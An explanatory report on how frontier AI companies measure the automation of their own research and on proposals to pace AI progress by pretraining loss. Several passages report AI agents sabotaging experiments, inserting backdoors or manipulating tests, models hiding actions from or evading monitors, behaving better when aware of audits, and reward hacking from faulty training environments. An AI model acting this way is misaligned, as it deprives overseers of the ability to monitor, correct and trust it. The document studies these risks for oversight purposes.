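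The wording of a staff survey matters as much as the answers. Anthropic appeared to claim, based on a staff survey, that AI had made its employees four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had released almost no details of the survey, and that the public could not tell what the company meant by the figure or how strongly it believed it. If staff meant that they finished coding tasks four times as fast, and coding was 40% of their work, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. If they meant that they got four times as much research done, the acceleration would already be drastic. Redwood still considers careful surveys one of the best available methods, especially for models that the public cannot use.

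The second survey covers decisions such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power among teams and whether to release a model. For each decision, staff would mark whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A company could add the questions to its existing sign-off process.

This could be the most informative metric on the list for anyone worried about AI research no longer needing people, because AI would first have to take over setting priorities. But the answers could mislead. Staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and a company could hand many decisions to AI and get worse decisions. The answers would also reveal the company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, possibly only as industry-wide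 totals.

#### Daily operations

A company would measure how researchers use their time by running software that classifies what is on their screens, probably with an AI model. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code and running experiments towards instructing AI and reviewing its work would be strong evidence of automation.

In the worked example, coding falls from 40% of a researcher's time to about 12% (8 parts out of the remaining 68), and everything else rises from 60% to 88%. Dividing 88 by 60 gives about 1.5, the total speed-up. If the other work has not changed, time records alone are therefore enough to estimate how much faster research is going. In practice the other work does change, because researchers take on more ambitious projects or spend time reviewing AI output, so this is only a rough check on the other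 figures. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees may reasonably dislike having their screens watched.

To measure defects in AI-generated work, a company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. It would record whether a person reviewed each item, what was wrong with it, how serious the problem was and when it was found. More defects at the same level of review would suggest that the AI's work needs closer checking. However, "human review" may mean a detailed audit at one company and a quick glance at another. The count would also miss any mistakes that nobody found, and review processes designed around human errors may be bad at spotting the AI's.

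The incident metric counts cases where AI tries to subvert real research work by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor or manipulating a test. The company would record the model, the task, how much freedom the AI had, how the company found out, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had merely misunderstood its instructions. A rise would normally mean that AI needs more oversight, but the count also depends on how many incidents the company detects. It will go up if the company installs a better monitor and down if models get better at hiding their actions, so a count of zero may mean that the models are excellent or that the company has no way to detect incidents. The company also has to adjust the count for the amount of agent activity, since twice as many agents would produce twice as many incidents with no change in behaviour.

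#### The organisation

The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending, including salaries, that goes to computing power. As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing, which raises the share. But the share can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it adds a $1 billion training run, the share rises to 80%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. A change in chip prices could also move the share.

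It therefore helps to know how the company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues propose separating pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, running models for the company's own staff, and serving customers. Faster growth in internal use than in customer use suggests automation, whereas similar growth in both may only mean that the business is expanding. Companies track this breakdown closely for planning, though their categories may differ. It is also among the data they least want rivals to see, because it reveals their resources and how productively they use them.

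Headcount is easier for outsiders to estimate, from sources such as LinkedIn, but harder to interpret. Fewer researchers could mean that AI has replaced some of them. But until automation is complete, AI can also make each remaining researcher more valuable, which might lead a company to hire more. These effects could offset each other, so a steady headcount doesn't prove that little has changed. Chan and colleagues also suggest watching for a widening gap between the most and least productive researchers, which could mean that some people are getting much more out of AI than others.

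Permission lists specify which actions AI may take without human approval, such as changing live code or starting a training run. A longer list suggests that AI is working more independently and that more could go wrong. But practice may differ from the listed policy, because people may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic put some of these ideas into practice on 17 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for coordination on pacing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also describes the methods so that other laboratories can use them.

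#### How much of the research AI does

For the first measurement, Anthropic adopted a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the release, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

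By August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it entirely by itself.

The index is a much better measure than the share of code, because it covers research tasks of every kind. But it measures how much of the work AI leads, and a task that AI leads could take a tenth of the time it used to or just as long. So the rise from under 1% to 26% cannot by itself show how much faster Anthropic's research is going. Some of the rise may also come from where the scale draws the line between collaborating and leading. If many tasks were just short of that line in February, one moderately better model could have moved them all past it by August.

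Using a separate version of Claude to grade Claude's work guards against some mistakes, but the two versions may share biases, such as overstating or understating what Claude contributed. Having people, ideally from another organisation, grade a sample of the tasks would show how much these biases affect the results. Anthropic would also need to update the task list regularly, since automation creates new work for people, such as reading the logs of AI agents.

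#### How well people oversee the agents

Anthropic monitors its agents in two ways. The first checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. In August, it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, which works out to more than 20,000 blocked actions that month. The second examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

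People look at about one flagged transcript in every 2,000, and whether that is enough depends on how well the automated ranking works. The block rate is also hard to interpret. It could be low because the agents rarely try anything dangerous or because the monitor misses most of their attempts. The sabotage experiments that Chan and colleagues propose would help distinguish between these explanations. If the monitor caught 95% of planted attempts, a rate of one blocked action in 47,000 would suggest that the agents rarely try anything dangerous.

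#### How the company divides its computing power

The third measurement covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and includes how computing power was divided between AI development and safety research. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of computing understates the effort spent on it. A company's figures will also be very different in the middle of a large training run than a month later, so the trend over several quarters would be more useful than a single week.

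Computing power is easier to verify than the other two measurements because chips and electricity are physical, whereas the degree to which Claude "led" a task is a judgement. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and so could be an important means of pacing AI development. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures.

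### OpenAI's inputs and outputs

OpenAI had published its own evidence eleven days before Anthropic. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than coding and experimentation had, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to scale up a system.

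OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are how much staff use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labour, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' views of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and a capability score called the OpenAI ECI.

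Several of these closely match GovAI's metrics. Comparing agent use with labour costs is arguably better than using the capital share, because a big training run would not distort it. The order from inputs to outputs also helps show bottlenecks. If inputs rise sharply while outputs barely change, something is holding the research back. If capability starts to rise faster than before, the bottleneck may be easing. Of the three outputs, only the capability score measures improvement in AI rather than an increase in activity.

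Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures cannot be compared. Anthropic reports the share of research that Claude leads, while OpenAI describes the kind of researcher its system can stand in for. If Anthropic's share reached 40% next quarter and OpenAI's agents took on two-week tasks, both companies would clearly be automating more of their research, but nobody could tell from those figures which was speeding up more.

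## Can a model's skill at predicting text serve as a common measure of progress?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe research automation in terms that outsiders cannot compare, but both also track pretraining loss, which is a single number. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that rival developers use the measure to agree on limits. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses for Anthropic's models and argued that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards a more dangerous way of building AI.

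### How the score works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, does the same for every other token in the test text, and averages the results:

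L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token in position i, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on everything before it. A token the model gave a 100% chance adds nothing to the sum, one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. The average, L, is the pretraining loss, measured in nats per token. Perplexity is e to the power L, so a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

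Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. An ideal compressor needs one bit to store a token it gave a 1-in-2 chance and three bits to store a token it gave a 1-in-8 chance, so a better predictor makes smaller files. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor.

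As models have become better at predicting text, they have tended to gain broader abilities, because much of what people write is hard to guess without understanding it. A model has to multiply to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and it can better predict the next line of a program if it can infer the program's purpose. Models learn spelling and grammar early, so more of the remaining error comes from tokens that are hard to predict, and a small improvement later can matter more than a large one at the start.

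*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) argues more formally that lowering a model's loss is equivalent to lengthening the time it can pass for human. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. A model's excess loss above that minimum measures how quickly an ideal judge can tell human writing from the model's. With an excess of 0.1 nats per token, the judge needs about 23 tokens of human text to find a person ten times as likely as the model to have written it. With an excess of 0.01, it takes about 230 tokens.

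But loss also depends on how confident a model is, so a confident model can have a lower loss than a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. Model A always gives the right answer a 55% chance, so it always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.60. Model B gives the right answer a 90% chance on four questions out of five and a 30% chance on the fifth. It picks wrongly a fifth of the time, yet its loss is only 0.33. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Loss and accuracy usually improve together over a large and varied body of text, but this is only an observed regularity.

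### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, the test text has been OpenAI's own internal code, which the company keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4.

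The loss then barely fell for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. The loss started to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the exchange.

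Pachocki links this fall in loss to new abilities. Models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Methods for checking whether a model behaves as intended should get worse, partly because more capable models more often recognise that they are being tested.

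Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on a first common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Pachocki did not specify a number for the first limit or say who would judge whether a company had met the milestone.

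Loss has several advantages as a common measure. It keeps falling after models have saturated ordinary benchmarks, it can change before anyone has thought of a test for a new ability, and a company can measure it before the riskier later stages of training begin. It also reflects improvements in methods, which computing power does not. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so fast that the computing power used in a training run is now a much worse guide than loss to how capable the model will be.

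Pachocki also conceded four weaknesses, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists in its response to the proposal:

- Developers' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss does not correspond to any evaluation that people could act on. Nobody can look up what a model at 0.70 will be able to do.
- Loss leaves out progress from outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that a perfect predictor would have.

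It is hard to judge how large an improvement is when the floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code removes over a third of the removable error if the floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if the floor is 0.50.

### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

The most striking feature of OpenAI's chart is the bend where loss begins to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because so few models come after the bend, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10.

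The difference greatly affects how soon OpenAI would reach any limit near 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, OpenAI would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old pace and under five months at the new one. Starting from the internal model, it would take about eleven weeks at the new pace.

One possible reason is that AI now speeds up the research itself. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects AI to contribute to them.

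In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then quickly scaled up using computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

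Anthropic's figures give some support to gw. If AI research automation had caused the bend, a similar one should appear at Anthropic, where AI does a large share of the research. The losses that 机器之心 gives for Anthropic's released models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best internal model had reached 0.225 by November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. That is roughly double the earlier pace, a large increase but far less than sevenfold. The averages hide some unevenness, since Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025 and then fell by 0.029 over the next fourteen months.

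The bend could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small. It consists only of code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they may have become better at this kind of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each token would contain more text to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 was really progress. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the whole curve, and a tokenizer change in 2024 could not have produced a steep fall in 2026.

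More data would settle much of this. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had only started using more computing power. Losses on ordinary prose would test the worry about code. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would publish their own figures, as Anthropic since has, because OpenAI's internal troubles would be unlikely to explain a bend in the trend at several companies at once.

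METR has also had to explain why other measures did not speed up as much. The time horizons it measures now double about twice as fast as they did up to 2025, and the ECI has not sped up nearly sevenfold either. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its normal research.

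The opposite mismatch had occurred earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Much of that acceleration happened in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Later, progress on loss sped up much more than progress on capability. Estimating capability from loss would therefore have given wrong results in both periods.

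### Equal losses, unequal abilities

This was the basis of Anthropic's first objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
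|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses of the two companies' models are on different scales. The capability scores are easier to compare, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

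GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, which is well over a year of progress at the recent rate. A common limit works worst for GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

A reasonable defence of loss starts from Raschka's description of pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. If OpenAI had put GPT-4.5 through as much reinforcement learning as o3, the result would presumably have beaten o3. On that view, loss indicates how far later training could take a model, which is worth knowing early, even though it doesn't show how far the company has actually taken it.

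Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained models underlying 19 open reasoning models (ones that anybody can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to frontier developers, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace.

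The past rate of progress at a fixed loss may not predict the future rate. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than it was when they could improve both. Open models might progress more slowly, though, because their makers can train on the answers of stronger frontier models, and those answers would improve more slowly if the frontier slowed down. Ivanov also notes that halving the pace of progress might still be worthwhile.

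### Comparing one company with another

The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are only three points apart in capability score. Their published losses are 0.237 for Anthropic's model and 0.761 for OpenAI's, a gap that, taken at face value, would put Anthropic years ahead.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), published the same day as Pachocki's post, identified part of the problem. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Shorter tokens are easier to guess, so Anthropic's models get a lower loss per token for the same skill, and a limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic well before OpenAI. Several OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer was not hard. Davidmanheim agreed that the wording allowed such an adjustment, but thought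 that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair.

The adjustment really is simple. Every text has a fixed length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, whichever tokenizer a company uses. If a token is b bytes long on average, then

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

where dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Take a model with a loss of 0.70 nats per token and tokens of 4 bytes. Its score is 0.70 / (4 × 0.693), or about 0.25 bits per byte. A second model has a loss of 0.60 and tokens of 3 bytes, which comes to about 0.29 bits per byte. The second model has the lower loss per token and is the worse predictor.

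Correcting for different tokenizers would not make the two companies' charts comparable, however. Tokenizers alone could explain the gap between 0.237 and 0.761 only if OpenAI's tokens were more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and tokenizers usually differ far less than that. Most of the gap probably comes from the test text, since each company tests on its own code. Code with a lot of boilerplate is easier to predict, and no conversion can correct for that.

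#### A shared test

Laboratories could make their results comparable by testing their models on the same text and reporting bits per byte. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026) think that a reasonable third party could make a suitable dataset fairly easily. Ivanov has done roughly this for open models, measuring a tokenizer-independent loss on nine datasets of code, web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data.

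The choice of text would still favour some companies over others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and the public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training about 12 times as efficient, against 3.7 times for better model designs. They compared the models on ten simple benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. A test on code would thus overstate the ability of a company's model if it had trained heavily on code. Ivanov's results are reassuring, since the main finding hardly changed between code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. Single datasets agreed with each other less well, so a shared test should draw on many.

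Contamination is harder to deal with. If some of the test text gets into a company's training data, the model can memorise it, and memorised tokens have a loss close to zero. Memorising just 4% of the test would lower a loss of 0.761 to about 0.73, a drop as large as the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. A company that wanted to impress investors might not search very hard for such leaks. Under a limit, companies would be keen to keep the test text out, because contamination would make a model seem closer to the limit than it was.

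The text has to stay secret to prevent contamination. OpenAI's method has an advantage here because the company's internal code has never been on the public web, but for the same reason nobody outside can repeat the measurement. A third party could hold a secret text instead. Then either the company would have to share its pretrained model, one of its most valuable secrets, or the third party would have to share the text, which would no longer be secret from the company. Using fresh text for each round would solve the problem of the company having seen it, but one quarter's text might be easier to predict than the last one's. The third party could correct for that by running the same old open model on every batch and reporting how much better each company's model did.

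A shared test would also rank the companies exactly. Pachocki admitted that even OpenAI's own figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The lack of a common scale has probably made it easier for the two companies to publish, since readers can't tell from either company's chart who is ahead in pretraining.

### Making a model look worse

A limit would give companies a reason to report a high loss, and Kaplan's second objection is that doing so would barely hurt their business. Customers pay for what the finished model can do and never see the pretraining loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, however, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, which auditors could detect more easily.

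A company could also raise its model's measured loss without cheating outright. 机器之心 reports several ways from Kaplan's post to do this without hurting the model after reinforcement learning. Engineers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add other training goals beside next-token prediction, or use a design such as text diffusion, which does not build text one token after another. They could also leave the test text in an unfamiliar format.

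Larsen and colleagues argue that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite too. An auditor would notice this immediately, but a company could easily make a subtler change. Suppose that line breaks make up 2% of the test text and that a model normally gives them a 60% chance. If the company trains the model to give them a 1% chance, the average loss rises by 0.02 × ln 60, or about 0.08. A model with a loss of 0.68, which is inside Pachocki's window of new capabilities, would then look like GPT-6.2 Astra.

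Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game than a pretrained model's perplexity, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging it on a known dataset would be trivial.

Crude sabotage is probably less of a worry than changes whose purpose is ambiguous. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try elicitation, which here means giving the model a little extra training to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. Training on a few thousand ordinary line breaks would undo the trick above. But a company might also switch to predicting several tokens at once or change its tokenizer, and it could have good research reasons for doing so. Auditors would then have to decide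 whether a real improvement in method counted as an evasion, while knowing much less about it than the company's engineers.

### Pushing companies towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that even if a limit worked as intended, companies could respond by taking a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and putting it through much heavier reinforcement learning. They could also include ordinary next-token prediction in that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path".

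The argument is that heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model to get high scores, whether or not it does what people wanted. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A scoring mistake in even one environment can reward bad behaviour, which more intense training then strengthens. Kaplan linked some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. A stronger pretrained model, by contrast, seems to generalise better from training that teaches it good behaviour.

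As evidence Kaplan gave the results of an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The bigger models did better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it knew it was being audited. Under a limit, companies would choose between reaching the same level of ability with a large pretrained model and moderate reinforcement learning, or with a small model and a lot of reinforcement learning. The comparison does not match that choice because the four models differ in ability as well as size. A better test would bring a small model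 up to Opus 5.5's capability score by reinforcement learning alone and then audit both.

OpenAI is worried about a risk in the other direction. Chain-of-thought monitors work only if a model has to write its reasoning down. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges these findings but replies that the monitoring models can get stronger too. They can, but even a stronger monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never wrote. Neither company has published a comparison of the two risks, so Kaplan's conclusion that limiting only pretraining is riskier remains a judgement.

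Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training, such as reinforcement learning, to produce a superhuman AI researcher without more pretraining. That AI researcher could most likely build smarter systems without crossing a limit on loss. Any lasting slowdown would therefore have to restrict more than pretraining.

### Whether a flawed limit is worth having

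The AI Futures Project supports the idea anyway. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and concluded that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". The unknown floor and the lack of a link to particular abilities make it hard to decide when to slow down. This does not trouble Larsen and colleagues, who think it is already time to slow down because alignment, security and society's readiness all lag too far behind.

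Their main reservation is what they call overhang. A limit on new models would not stop researchers from finding better ways to train them. Those discoveries would accumulate unused, and a spy or a leak could pass them to somebody outside the agreement. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump close to where they would have been without the limit. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same concern. Stein-Perlman considers it serious enough to call the whole approach bad, and would rather limit the computing power that goes into AI research or delay deployment.

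Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang. If companies move computing power from capabilities research to safety, they can move it back, and if they delay the use of finished models, those models accumulate. A delay still gives researchers more time, and it is a net loss only if the later burst does more harm than the extra months did good. This seems right, but how much good the extra months do depends on whether researchers can develop better monitoring in that time, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The AI Futures Project would be much more enthusiastic about a version that also limited research on pretraining methods.

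Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst cases of gaming and could amend the standard over time. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance. They think a weak standard might crowd out a better one, but that a first standard would more likely give people something to add to.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track broad capability after training (as measured by the ECI), a model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much people remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test the strongest internal models. A company would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, to leave time for testing.

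The practical reason to combine these figures is that they become available at different times. A company that sees an unexpectedly low loss during pretraining can prepare stricter tests and monitoring before the model is finished. But the decision to stop or continue would rest mainly on the capability score, which would have flagged o3.

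## What would a standard capability report contain?

Companies can use a capability score to decide whether to slow down only if they all measure it the same way. A reporting format is an agreement on which fields each company fills in, the units and methods, the dates, and who receives the figures. Frontier laboratories have not announced one for capability indicators, though some seem willing. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures, and Anthropic plans to share data on several of them with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of the post.

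Laboratories could build on several formats that researchers and the industry have drafted since 2024. These are mostly meant to show whether a company is managing dangers rather than how fast it is advancing.

### Five existing proposals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the earliest scheme, in which developers report to one another as well as to governments. Only governments receive details of development and deployment, including training runs, computing power and general capabilities. Governments, outside experts and other developers all receive evidence of risks and harms, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer receives information only if it contributes some. It might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as it reports in good faith.

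This division would keep most progress data away from rivals. A laboratory would tell rivals that its new model could find unknown security flaws, but not that the model had scored ten points above the last one. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they do not define the boundary precisely.

Reporting could also begin before a model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could disclose before a frontier training run:

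- when training will start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what is in the training data
- how capable the company expects the model to be
- how the company will monitor the run
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how large it is
- what security measures are in place
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The company would publish what it could and give the rest to a trusted recipient such as its home government. Some of these figures can be checked against one another, because dates, computing power, data and capability should be roughly in proportion. This check gets weaker as algorithms improve, because modest computing power no longer implies a weak model.

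*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is one of two proposals from that year that cover models a company already uses internally. It lists 15 questions for developers about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and recommends starting with four: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the first of these four deals with capability.

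*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that companies argue each model is safe to use internally. The argument covers whether the model could do serious harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive) and whether it would get the chance (opportunity). Capability indicators come under means and include the Epoch Capabilities Index, tests of AI research skill and evidence of how much the model contributes to real research.

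The proposal by Delaney and colleagues focuses on systems that are riskier than anything the company has released, while the one by Charnock and colleagues includes any model whose work shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This wider definition is better for tracking AI research automation, since a company could automate much of its research with a model it already sells.

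The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* from March 2025 gives an example of how to vary detail by audience, though it covers only biological safety tests. The public gets the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and full results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks, which can include rival developers, also get detailed methods and analysis. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets go only to those who need them to act.

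| Proposal | Main fields | Timing or trigger | Recipients | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Development, risks, safeguards | Left open | Governments; developers and experts for risks and safeguards | Commercial detail for governments only |
| Belfield | Dates, computing power, data, expected capability, monitoring plan | Before training | Public or home government | Limited public version, fuller confidential one |
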